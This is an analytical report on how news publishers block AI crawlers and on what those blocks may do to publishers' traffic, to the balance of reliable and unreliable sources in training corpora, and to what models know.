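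Counts of sites that block "any AI crawler" can also rise because there are more crawlers to block, even if attitudes to a particular company haven't changed. The journalist Ben Welsh tracks the robots.txt files of more than 1,100 news sites. In early 2024, Fletcher reported that around half of them blocked OpenAI. HasData used Welsh's list in July 2026 and found that 50.5% blocked GPTBot. The methods may differ slightly, but these figures show little sign of a steady rise in news sites blocking OpenAI. Most of that blocking seems to have begun in the first months, and the later growth among large sites probably comes more from blocks on other crawlers.

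Publishers also block training crawlers more often than retrieval crawlers. Of FT Strategies' 70 publishers, 39 fully block GPTBot and only 16 fully block OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Twenty-three block the training crawler but give the search crawler at least some access, and all 70 leave at least part of their sites open to Googlebot. BuzzStream reports that 71% of the sites it studied block at least one retrieval crawler, but fewer block any particular one, with 40% blocking ChatGPT-User and 17% blocking Perplexity's equivalent. Assistants may therefore still be able to look up articles on the four in five big news sites that "block AI".

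The share of publishers that block all AI crawlers is less certain than the share that block only some, because two counts from the same data contradict each other. BuzzStream reports that 14% of the sites it studied, or about 14 sites, block all 11 crawlers it checked. Tobitt, working from BuzzStream's data, lists 17 such sites among the top 50 alone.

### Who blocks

Large publishers are more likely to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about 75% of 30 leading newspaper sites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, while under 60% of the 500 largest news sites had blocked AI crawlers. Size made only a slight difference among the popular outlets in Fletcher's study, but the gap is probably wider between the top of the market and everyone else. The South African researchers found that mostly big, well-resourced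 publishers block crawlers, while most community and local-language papers leave their sites open. They attribute this to a lack of technical staff and dependence on Google for readers.

Fletcher also found that 57% of newspaper and magazine sites blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online. Print publishers may block more because they have more subscriptions and older archives to protect, though Fletcher did not test that. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

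Differences between countries are harder to measure because the samples vary. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* compares South Africa's blocking rate of 30.4% with the rates Fletcher found among leading publishers in the Global North. But Fletcher looked at 15 popular sites per country, while the South African study included hundreds of small ones, which would lower the rate in any country. The comparison with Brazil is fairer because both studies covered national lists of news sites. About three quarters of the sites in each country have a robots.txt file, but South African sites are four times as likely to use it to block an AI crawler. The South African rate had risen by only 0.7 percentage points since December 2025.

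In May 2026, Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, grouped news sites among the world's 10,000 busiest domains by country-code ending, such as .de. The share blocking at least one AI crawler was 88% for German sites, 80% for French, 25% for Japanese and zero for Russian. Thunderbit concludes that law is the main cause of these differences, citing the European Union's legal opt-out and Japan's permission for AI training without consent. Its own figures don't fit this explanation well, because none of the six Greek sites blocked any AI crawlers and only three of the seven Polish ones did, although EU law applies in both countries. The United States has no comparable opt-out law, yet a larger share of its leading sites blocked OpenAI than in any other country in Fletcher's study. Thunderbit's percentages are also uncertain because each is based on only 5 to 25 sites.

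Some smaller publishers outside Europe and North America have relied on Cloudflare to state their refusal. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 publishers whose files contain Cloudflare's AI instruction, and 14 of them are in places such as Bolivia, Chad, Cambodia and Bangladesh. All 21 allow search and refuse training. Until September 2026, Cloudflare could automatically add such an instruction to a customer's robots.txt file, along with a ban on GPTBot. HasData found this text in archived files from 118 sites, including the investigative outlet Bellingcat and the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*. On 16 September, a day after Cloudflare changed its system, the text was gone from all of them. The replacement has no effect until an existing customer confirms it, so a publisher who never logs in may no longer have a written refusal.

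### Lists of approved crawlers

Some large publishers now refuse every crawler they have not approved. In robots.txt, they can use an asterisk to ban all crawlers, then add a group of rules for each one they want to admit. The ban covers new crawlers automatically, so publishers don't have to keep adding names to block.

*The Atlantic* began admitting only whitelisted bots in late 2025 and People Inc. in early 2026, followed by Reuters and *Time* in May, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. *Time* admits about 70 bots, some of which only keep its website running. People Inc. went from blocking roughly 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000. The change also broke its email syndication for about five minutes, because the company had forgotten that its partners' systems check links before publishing.

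Reuters blocks bots by default, with exceptions for those that bring in licensing income, readers or advertising, or that the site needs to function. Its robots.txt file allows some bots from Amazon, Google, Bing and Yahoo, as well as ChatGPT's user agent. This gives several of the biggest AI and search companies some access, but a small developer or university is blocked unless Reuters has approved its crawler.

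Reuters enforces its list partly through robots.txt. According to Digiday, TollBit, which runs a marketplace for publishers' content, found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. Reuters executives accept this and say they aim to make scraping harder. A company that has to disguise its crawler pays more for each page, which makes a licence look cheaper.

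Approved lists also complicate the audits. Fletcher counted a site that refused all crawlers as blocking AI, but HasData counts only rules that name an AI crawler. If a newspaper replaces a long list of bans with a single asterisk (*) rule that blocks every crawler it hasn't approved, it could drop out of HasData's count while blocking more crawlers than before.

### What happens when a crawler asks for the page

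HasData also tested whether sites enforced their rules. It requested pages twice from the same American internet address, once as an ordinary browser and once under GPTBot's name. In July, news sites served pages to the browser 83.8% of the time and to the simulated GPTBot 54.2% of the time. By September, the rates were 83.1% and 47.2%.

The number of news sites that refused GPTBot without a written ban rose from 78 to 133. Written bans meanwhile became less common, so a count of robots.txt files would have suggested that news was opening up. About a third of the sites with a written ban in September still sent the page. The test requests did not come from OpenAI's addresses, and a site that checks addresses might treat the real GPTBot differently, especially if it has a contract with OpenAI. The test is therefore good evidence that servers have become more likely to refuse requests labeled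 GPTBot, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI can collect.

Publishers can also block more crawlers than they intend. Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 it would treat crawlers that combine search and training according to the strictest rule that applied to them. Customers who had blocked training would then also block Googlebot and Bingbot unless they changed their settings. A newspaper that meant only to refuse training could lose its place in ordinary search and in the assistants that depend on Bing's index.

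### What blocking does to a publisher's traffic

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers might lose readers if fewer people see its name or links in AI answers. Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, tested this with traffic data for 30 American newspaper sites from before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in visits at sites that blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked them yet or never did. For example, if visits fell by 10% in the first group and 3% in the second, they would attribute about 7 percentage points of the fall to blocking.

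The paper's estimate has changed between versions. The 16 April 2026 version estimates that weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a block. Three sources of traffic data gave similar results, but with wide margins of error.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore, a panel of US households | −6% | −14% to +2% |

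The Comscore figure matters because it comes from people's browsing, so the loss of bot traffic can't explain it. It is also the least precise of the three figures, and its range includes no change. Zhao and Berman also checked for other explanations. Visits had not been falling faster at the sites that were about to block, and 19 of the 24 sites that blocked made no other changes to their robots.txt files around that time. When Zhao and Berman randomly assigned false blocking dates, the fall largely disappeared.

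The estimates are still uncertain, partly because only six of the 30 sites never blocked, which leaves few for comparison once the others have done so. The estimates remain negative over a longer period, but after about 20 weeks they are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The mechanism is also uncertain. A model takes months to train, so six weeks of blocking GPTBot could hardly have changed what ChatGPT had learned. Any quick effect would have to come through retrieval, but Zhao and Berman acknowledge that AI tools sent publishers little traffic at the time. They think it more likely that fewer people saw a newspaper's name in an answer and later visited its site directly.

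Chatbots were still sending few readers to news sites in 2025. Davis cites South African Competition Commission figures showing just under two million visits from popular chatbots to 222 sites between January and May. Reuters told Digiday that its traffic had not fallen since it adopted its approved list. It had spent two years monitoring bots to learn which it could refuse without losing revenue, so its experience may not apply to a publisher that blocks all bots at once.

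The effect also seems to depend on a site's size. Zhao and Berman found the 7% fall among the 50 largest news sites, a smaller and statistically uncertain fall among the next 50, and no fall among sites ranked 101 to 500. Traffic estimates are less accurate for smaller sites, so they could have missed a modest loss, but their results give little reason to expect a local newspaper to lose readers by blocking crawlers.

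## Whether blocking tilts training text towards unreliable sources

News sites with good records for accuracy block AI crawlers far more often than sites that publish falsehoods. The effect on the text that models learn from is harder to establish, because news is a small part of most training corpora and developers filter what they collect. Studies have not yet linked the blocks to false answers from models.

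### Which news sites block

The two main studies both rely on Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation that grades news outlets on accuracy and political leaning. According to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), the reviewers check at least ten headlines and five stories from each outlet and score it from 0 (always factual) to 10. Because the grade applies to the whole outlet, a false article in a well-rated newspaper is counted as reliable text and an accurate football report on a conspiracy site as unreliable.

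Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used these grades to draw up two lists. The 3,369 reputable sites had high marks for accuracy and at most a moderate political lean. The 710 misinformation sites had low marks and a label for questionable or conspiracy content. The team searched each site's robots.txt file for full bans on any of 63 AI user agents. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones banned at least one agent, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file. When working sites without one are included, the shares with a ban are about 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

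Most of this gap opened within months of GPTBot's arrival. Archived files show that 23% of the reputable sites had a ban in September 2023, 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites with a ban rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The two lists leave out the many outlets in between. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti covered more of the range by checking 3,668 rated outlets, though only for bans on GPTBot. They found bans at 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The mixed group's rate is therefore much closer to the low group's than to the high group's. Bans also varied by political leaning, with rates of 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Both patterns may largely reflect the same newsrooms, if neutral outlets also tend to be rated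 high for factual reporting.

Both studies would be wrong in the same way if Media Bias/Fact Check's grades were biased. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the grades involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets. But a second rating company, NewsGuard, found the same pattern. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, applied NewsGuard's scores to the 500 news sites with the most engagement and checked whether they blocked any of seven crawlers. Only 23 of the sites had low scores, and two of those blocked any of the crawlers. One of the two was MSNBC, so the result for low-quality sites depends on a couple of disputable scores. NewsGuard also licenses its ratings to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

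| Study | Crawlers checked | Group | Share with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Any of 63 | Reputable | 60.0% |
| | | Misinformation | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | GPTBot | High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| | | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | | Low | 3.7% |
| Brewster and colleagues | Any of seven | High quality | 67% |
| | | Medium | 37% |
| | | Low | 9% |

### Why the gap exists

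Large publishers block more than small ones, so the gap might reflect size rather than reliability. To test this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the blocking sites in each group, using the Tranco list of most-visited websites. The two groups looked alike down to about the 10,000th place but differed clearly below it, and they concluded that popularity alone does not explain the gap.

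This check is loose because it doesn't match reputable and misinformation sites of similar size, staffing or business model. The team left those factors to later work. Their data also suggest that popularity plays some part. Of the 14 working misinformation sites in the top 10,000, four banned at least one AI crawler. That is a much higher rate than among misinformation sites in general, though 14 sites are too few to support a firm conclusion.

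Default settings are another possible explanation. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany to find out who had written their opt-outs. Platforms and hosting companies had set between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs by default, depending on the country. Most of these sites are not news sites, but newspapers also share owners and software. In July 2024, 26 reputable sites replaced partial access for Perplexity's crawler with a full ban. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers follow AI news closely, since reports that the crawler ignored robots.txt had appeared a month earlier. But a few owners could also have made the change across all 26 sites.

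A crawler that follows blocking rules skips a blocked page whoever wrote the rule, so none of this changes what it may collect. But this does make it harder to predict whether the gap will last. If misinformation sites stay open to crawlers only because nobody has changed their settings, one large hosting company could block crawlers from many of them at once.

Some misinformation sites may already be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, reputable and misinformation sites blocked the requests at similar rates, 24.8% and 25.6%. Under another Anthropic name, Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names had also banned both in robots.txt, so security software may be responsible for much of the blocking.

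### From blocked sites to a tilted corpus

If reputable sites block crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, misinformation can make up a larger share of the training text even as its amount falls. For example, a hypothetical corpus might contain 100 sites of equal size, of which 90 are reputable and 10 publish misinformation. If half of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites block the crawler, 45 reputable sites and an average of 9.5 misinformation sites remain. Misinformation's share rises from 10% to about 17% (9.5 out of 54.5).

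In general, if misinformation starts with a share *m* of the text, and the blocking rates are *b* for reputable sites and *c* for misinformation sites, then:

new share = *m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)]

The example's blocking rates are realistic for GPTBot. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites studied by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues banned it, compared with 4.8% of the misinformation sites. The other assumptions are much less realistic, and changing them one at a time gives quite different results.

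| Change to the example | Misinformation share before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 17% |
| Each reputable site has ten times as much text | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| The reputable sites that block hold 70% of the reputable text | 10% | 26% |
| A filter removes half of the misinformation | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Licences restore half of the blocked articles | 10% | 12% |
| The developer adds an equally large crawl from before the blocks | 10% | 13% |

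Site size can raise or lower the result. A big newspaper has far more pages than a typical conspiracy site, so misinformation probably makes up less than 10% of the text before any blocking. But the biggest newspapers are the most likely to block, so the blocked half of the reputable sites may hold well over half of the reputable text.

Filters lower the share of misinformation but do not remove the tilt. In the example, blocking still nearly doubles the share that remains after filtering. A filter's effect depends on what developers choose to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda before training. Russian law restricts what people may publish about subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects tend to give only the state's view. A filter aimed at a known problem like this can offset a tilt. General quality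 filters are less predictable, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point to evidence that some have disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

Licensed articles can offset any tilt towards unreliable sources for companies that pay for them, but not for a university that trains only on free web data. Crawls from before the blocking help anyone who has kept them, and FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, still includes text collected from 2013 onwards. Those older crawls contain nothing about later events, so any tilt should be strongest in what a model learns about recent news.

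### What has changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's first release of crawled text from 2020 with a release from 2025. Outlets rated highly for factual reporting supplied only 0.46% of the tokens in the first, before any of them had blocked GPTBot, and 0.26% in the second. That fall of about two fifths is roughly what one would expect if half of those outlets had blocked Common Crawl.

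Hyperpartisan text, from sites far to the left or right, became more common. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the right-wing share rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and the left-wing share from 18.9% to 22.4%. The paper doesn't specify, but these are presumably shares of the text from sites with a political rating rather than of the whole corpus, since most web pages have nothing to do with politics.

A second measure, independent of Media Bias/Fact Check, scores each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it. The scores come from earlier research by Robertson and colleagues, who matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records. On this scale, sites with strongly one-sided audiences went from 27.7% of the text to 31.0%. The paper's closing discussion gives much larger increases, of 54.6% for the hyperpartisan left and 43.5% for the right, which it describes as comparing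 the periods before and after 2023. These figures do not match the results section, where the relative increases are 18.6% for the left and 28.8% for the right by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and 12.1% overall by audience. The smaller figures are safer to use because the paper reports the shares behind them.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that they infer no cause. What partisan sites published and which pages Common Crawl visited also changed between 2020 and 2025, and more than half of that period passed before GPTBot existed.

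Some evidence still points to the blocks. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl. Three years later, 18.5% of sites with balanced audiences blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those with one-sided audiences, and the pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar. With the GPTBot rates, the formula above raises a hyperpartisan share of 27.7% to about 30%, close to the 31.0% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula ignores site size, but blocking on this scale would be enough to cause most of the change.

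In the same paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the language model that FineWeb's makers use to pick out educational text. The share that passed rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This makes a general decline in the corpus's quality unlikely, but it doesn't show that the news in it is as accurate as before, because the score measures how instructive a text is, and a clear, well-organised article can still be false.

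Common Crawl also runs a separate archive of news articles. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) found that the archive's monthly intake peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped from 2023 onwards. The paper suggests that bans on Common Crawl's crawler may be connected with the drop, but it did not test this.

### State media in the same corpus

The evidence is clearer for state-run and public broadcasters, because researchers have counted their pages in each crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that grades such media by funding, ownership and editorial control. They separated independent outlets, such as the BBC, from government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages from the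 two groups in 2013, about 70% in late 2023 and 93% by mid-2025.

The controlled outlets' share rose for different reasons at different times. In 2016, their number of pages more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In the recent jump, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled ones changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers opting out. They inferred this from the page counts and did not check each broadcaster's robots.txt, but it is hard to see what else would have reduced the independent pages so much more than the controlled ones.

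Some of the increase depends on how outlets are labelled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year, and State Media Monitor had just moved the parent agency of Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%. The controlled label also doesn't mean that an outlet's reporting is false. The category includes Al Jazeera, and Li and colleagues don't judge any outlet's accuracy.

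In English, all state media made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's pages in 2025, so even if controlled outlets supplied all of those pages, very little of the corpus would change. Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supply 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets account for more than half of those pages in both languages. Li and colleagues do not attribute this to opt-outs. But because these languages have so little other text, losing one independent broadcaster would matter far more than it would in English.

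### Whether the tilt reaches answers

A change in training text matters to users only if it changes models' answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between the political positions in open training datasets and those in models' answers. All the datasets they studied leaned left. Access to right-leaning outlets has therefore not made training datasets lean right, although it may have made them lean left a little less.

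An experiment in *Nature* comes closer to showing cause. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or a random sample of web text. They then asked each version questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy".

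This experiment shows that a modest amount of slanted text can shift a model's answers, but it did not test opt-outs. The researchers added concentrated slanted text to the training data of a model previously trained on little Chinese, whereas blocking removes reliable text from a corpus of trillions of words. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate they were.

Waight and colleagues also found that scripted text spreads well beyond the outlets that first publish it. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset closely matched state-coordinated articles, but only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who excluded every state outlet by name would still collect most of this material from other websites.

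Models may partly compensate by rating some sources as less credible than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that one model's internal credibility ranking of eight news brands had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's grades. With only eight brands, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. A model that rates a source as less credible might repeat fewer of its claims, but training text often isn't clearly labelled with its source, especially when other sites have copied it.

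An assistant can also draw on slanted pages it retrieves while answering, even if it never trained on them. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models which country various disputed territories belong to and letting them consult different sources. Consulting Wikipedia brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's own account in seven of eight test conditions. Consulting state media moved them further from Wikipedia's account in eight of 16 conditions and closer in two. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the leading systems, and Li and colleagues say that newer ones need testing.

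NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test with more reassuring results. The American radio network and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about the subjects of known false narratives, and the chatbots failed less often. The comparison is rough, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a falsehood or accepted a false premise, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. AI answers largely cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates to the search results, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they handled those pages rather than from finding better ones.

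## Whether models trained without blocked pages know less

The small models that Fan and colleagues trained without opted-out pages lost little general knowledge, probably because other websites repeat most of the information on blocked pages. Facts that few sites repeat are more likely to be lost, but the experiments provide little evidence about them because the tests seldom cover such facts and the models were mostly too small to learn them.

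### How repetition protects a fact

A fact drops out of a training corpus only when every page that states it is gone. If each source independently blocks AI crawlers with probability *p*, a fact found in *k* sources disappears with probability *p*ᵏ. For example, if *p* is 50%, a council vote that only the local paper reported has a 50% chance of disappearing. If ten outlets reported it, the chance is about 0.1%.

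| Sources that reported the fact | Chance of losing it if 10% block | If 50% block | If 80% block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 11% |

Audits found blocking rates close to these three for popular websites in general, a broad list of news sites, and the largest British and American news sites. A fact that appears on ten ordinary websites is therefore much more likely to remain available for training than one that appears only in ten big newspapers.

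Newspapers also don't decide independently whether to block, because a chain can set one policy for all its titles. If ten papers report the vote but one company owns eight of them, there are only three separate decisions. The chance of losing the fact is then 0.5³, or 12.5%, more than a hundred times the chance with ten independent papers. Blocking also varies with an outlet's reliability. At the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot, a fact reported only by three outlets rated high for accuracy has a 17% chance of disappearing, compared with 0.005% for a claim made only by three outlets rated low.

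The formula may also be too optimistic because it assumes one surviving copy is enough. A model may need several copies of a fact in its training data before it can state it. If it needs three copies and half of all sources block, a fact in ten independent sources has a 5.5% chance of having too few copies left, and a fact in five has a 50% chance.

Reposts and wire stories also help keep a fact in the training data when a publisher opts out. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for runs of 50 words that also appeared in articles on nytimes.com. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents contained one. After the team removed every site that had opted out, including the *New York Times*, 0.267% still did. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles, such as a *Times* report on a new quantum computing laboratory that a blog had copied. An Associated Press report on 59 pneumonia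 patients in Wuhan also remained, because it had appeared in *Hamodia*, a Jewish newspaper, as well as on Medical Xpress, a news site that blocks crawlers.

Some matches are weaker evidence of republication. For example, the text that still matched the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange included lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that a user had quoted there. A search for shared wording also misses sites that reported the same fact in their own words, so it can't measure how many facts survived.

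### Training the same model twice

Fan and colleagues also tested how removing opted-out pages affects a model. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between a model trained with those pages and an otherwise identical model trained without them. The gap depends on the test, the model's design and size, and how much text it is trained on.

The team collected websites' robots.txt files from January 2025 and dropped every page whose site barred at least one of 11 AI crawlers, or all crawlers, from fetching it. This removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. The mix of subjects hardly changed, although news articles and science and technology pages made up a smaller share and personal blogs a larger one.

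They then trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on 100 billion tokens per model. They trained the first on the full corpus and the second on the filtered corpus. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, whether or not those publishers had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens. They tested all three models on ten standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language.

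| Training text | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% |
| Opted-out pages removed | 42.8% |
| Opted-out pages and 1,158 news publishers removed | 42.6% |

The model without the opted-out pages scored 0.3 points higher, but this doesn't mean that removing them helped. Its lead comes from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% and the model with all pages scored 52.2%. Each question has two options, so guessing scores about 50%. Without Winogrande, the model with all pages leads, with an average of 41.4% to 41.1%. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

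A second set of tests, called Pinocchio, sorts factual questions by kind. The model trained without opted-out pages did noticeably worse on structured knowledge, meaning facts from tables, lists and databases, and on adversarial questions, which contain statements altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think the drop on structured knowledge comes from missing science and medical pages, where tables are common. They also think newspaper articles help a model resist false statements. They found no drop on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, even with all 1,158 news publishers removed from the training data. The Pinocchio gaps were also smaller in models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens.

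### Putting the pages back

Training two models from scratch is expensive, so the team also used a cheaper method. They took a model trained only on permitted pages and gave it a final phase of training. Some versions of that phase included blocked pages on one subject. The scores below come from models trained on 1.6 trillion tokens before a final phase of 100 billion.

| Pages restored in the final phase | PubMedQA (medical research) | Pinocchio's health and science questions | Pinocchio's questions on changing facts |
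|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% | 52.8% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% | 54.1% |
| Medical | 63.0% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% | 51.9% |

Restoring medical pages raised scores on both medical tests, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Restoring news pages made little difference, apart from a 1.3-point gain on changing facts that could be chance. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, restoring news pages raised the changing-facts score by a similar amount, but so did restoring medical pages. The shorter run also showed no gain on PubMedQA from restoring medical pages, so the evidence that models lose medical knowledge without them comes mainly from the longer run.

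Medical pages may have stood out partly because there were more of them. The team restored pages from nine medical sites, including WebMD and BioMed Central, which held about 10 billion tokens, and from ten news sites, including the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, which held about 1 billion. The team added these pages to the permitted corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens in their natural proportions. A final phase of 100 billion tokens would therefore have included only about 22 million tokens of restored news, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from news.

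### Questions written from the New York Times

Fan and colleagues also tested models on facts from particular articles, which is closer to the publishers' concern than general knowledge. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write multiple-choice questions about 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the full corpus. Each question required combining details from an article. They kept 1,000 questions, each with four options.

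Each model answered 1,000 questions. The model trained on all pages got 28.9% right, the model without opted-out pages got 27.5%, and the one with all 1,158 news publishers removed got 27.3%. These scores are too close to support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that a model loses some specific knowledge from the *Times* when its developer obeys opt-outs. The 95% range for the difference between 28.9% and 27.5% runs from about −2.5 to +5.3 points, if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Guessing would score 25%, so none of the models knew much of what the articles reported. Restoring blocked pages late in training also failed to show a clear benefit. A model that got all of them back scored 26.9%, lower than the model that never had them.

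The model whose corpus included the blocked pages may not have been trained on most of the articles behind the questions. It was trained on 100 billion tokens from a corpus of more than 4.5 trillion, or roughly 2%. If those tokens were a random sample, they included the source articles for only about 20 of the 1,000 questions. Learning those articles perfectly would have raised the model's score by about 1.5 points.

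After training on 1.7 trillion tokens, a model without opted-out pages scored 30.2%, and one with blocked news restored in the final phase scored 30.1%. Both were trained on far more text than the models in the smaller runs, but the restored news was a tiny part of the second model's training text.

Much larger models did far better on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.0% with the article in front of it and 91.7% without it, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% without it. These models may have learned the facts from the *Times*, from copies or from other outlets' reports. They may also have worked out many answers from the wording, particularly DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the questions. That would make the questions a poor test of whether the models were trained on *Times* articles.

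The experiment found somewhat clearer signs that models copy less when publishers opt out. When Fan and colleagues gave the models the opening of a *Times* article, the longest passage reproduced by models trained without opted-out pages was on average about 8% shorter than the longest reproduced by models trained with them. This matters to publishers concerned about copyright, but a model may still know an article's facts even if it can't reproduce the wording.

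### Where a loss could hide

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 1.5 billion parameters has limited room for obscure facts. Several of their tests were too hard for a model that size. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five options, the models scored between 20% and 21%, about what random guessing would give, so the test can't show whether one of them knows less than the others.

Larger models might lose more from blocking, because they memorise rare facts more easily and so benefit more from pages whose content few other sites repeat. On the *Times* questions, scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 24.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 36.4% at 7 billion. But a larger model may also need fewer copies of a fact to learn it, which would make the remaining copies more useful. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller in a frontier model than in smaller models.

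The January 2025 cut-off leaves out the lists of approved crawlers that *The Atlantic*, People Inc. and Reuters have since adopted. The version with 1,158 news publishers removed partly makes up for this, since it excludes much more than was blocked in early 2025. But it doesn't show what would happen if blogs, forums and reference sites, which repeat the news, opted out too.

Many of the test facts were never at much risk of being lost, because they are also in Wikipedia. Pinocchio takes its questions on structured knowledge, changing facts and combinations of facts from there, along with at least some of its adversarial questions. Wikipedia repeats what newspapers report, and it was not among the sites the team had to remove in bulk, so a model trained without any newspapers can still learn those facts. Wikipedia would probably not cover the council's vote on the swimming pool, so the model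 could miss it.

FineWeb-Edu has a similar bias because it selects educational pages, which favours explanations over short news reports. A 300-word story about a council meeting could have been missing from both the full corpus and the filtered one. The comparison would then show no loss, even though neither model had learned what happened at the meeting.

### Newspapers and books in Norwegian

A Norwegian experiment found a larger benefit from newspapers, in a language with much less text available. After authors' and publishers' organisations asked for compensation in 2023, Norway's culture ministry told the National Library to find out how valuable their work was for training AI models. The library and two universities trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*).

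The basic corpus had 40 billion words of mostly freely available text, including Wikipedia, government reports and web pages. The extended corpus had 82 billion words because it added publishers' books and newspapers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the balance of languages. The teams trained a model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps. They also trained the finished basic model for another 10,000 steps on particular kinds of publishers' text. The scores are averages across 28 tasks in Norwegian.

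| Publishers' text added | Words | Average change from the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |
| All of it, in a model trained from scratch | 26.1 billion | +6.73% |

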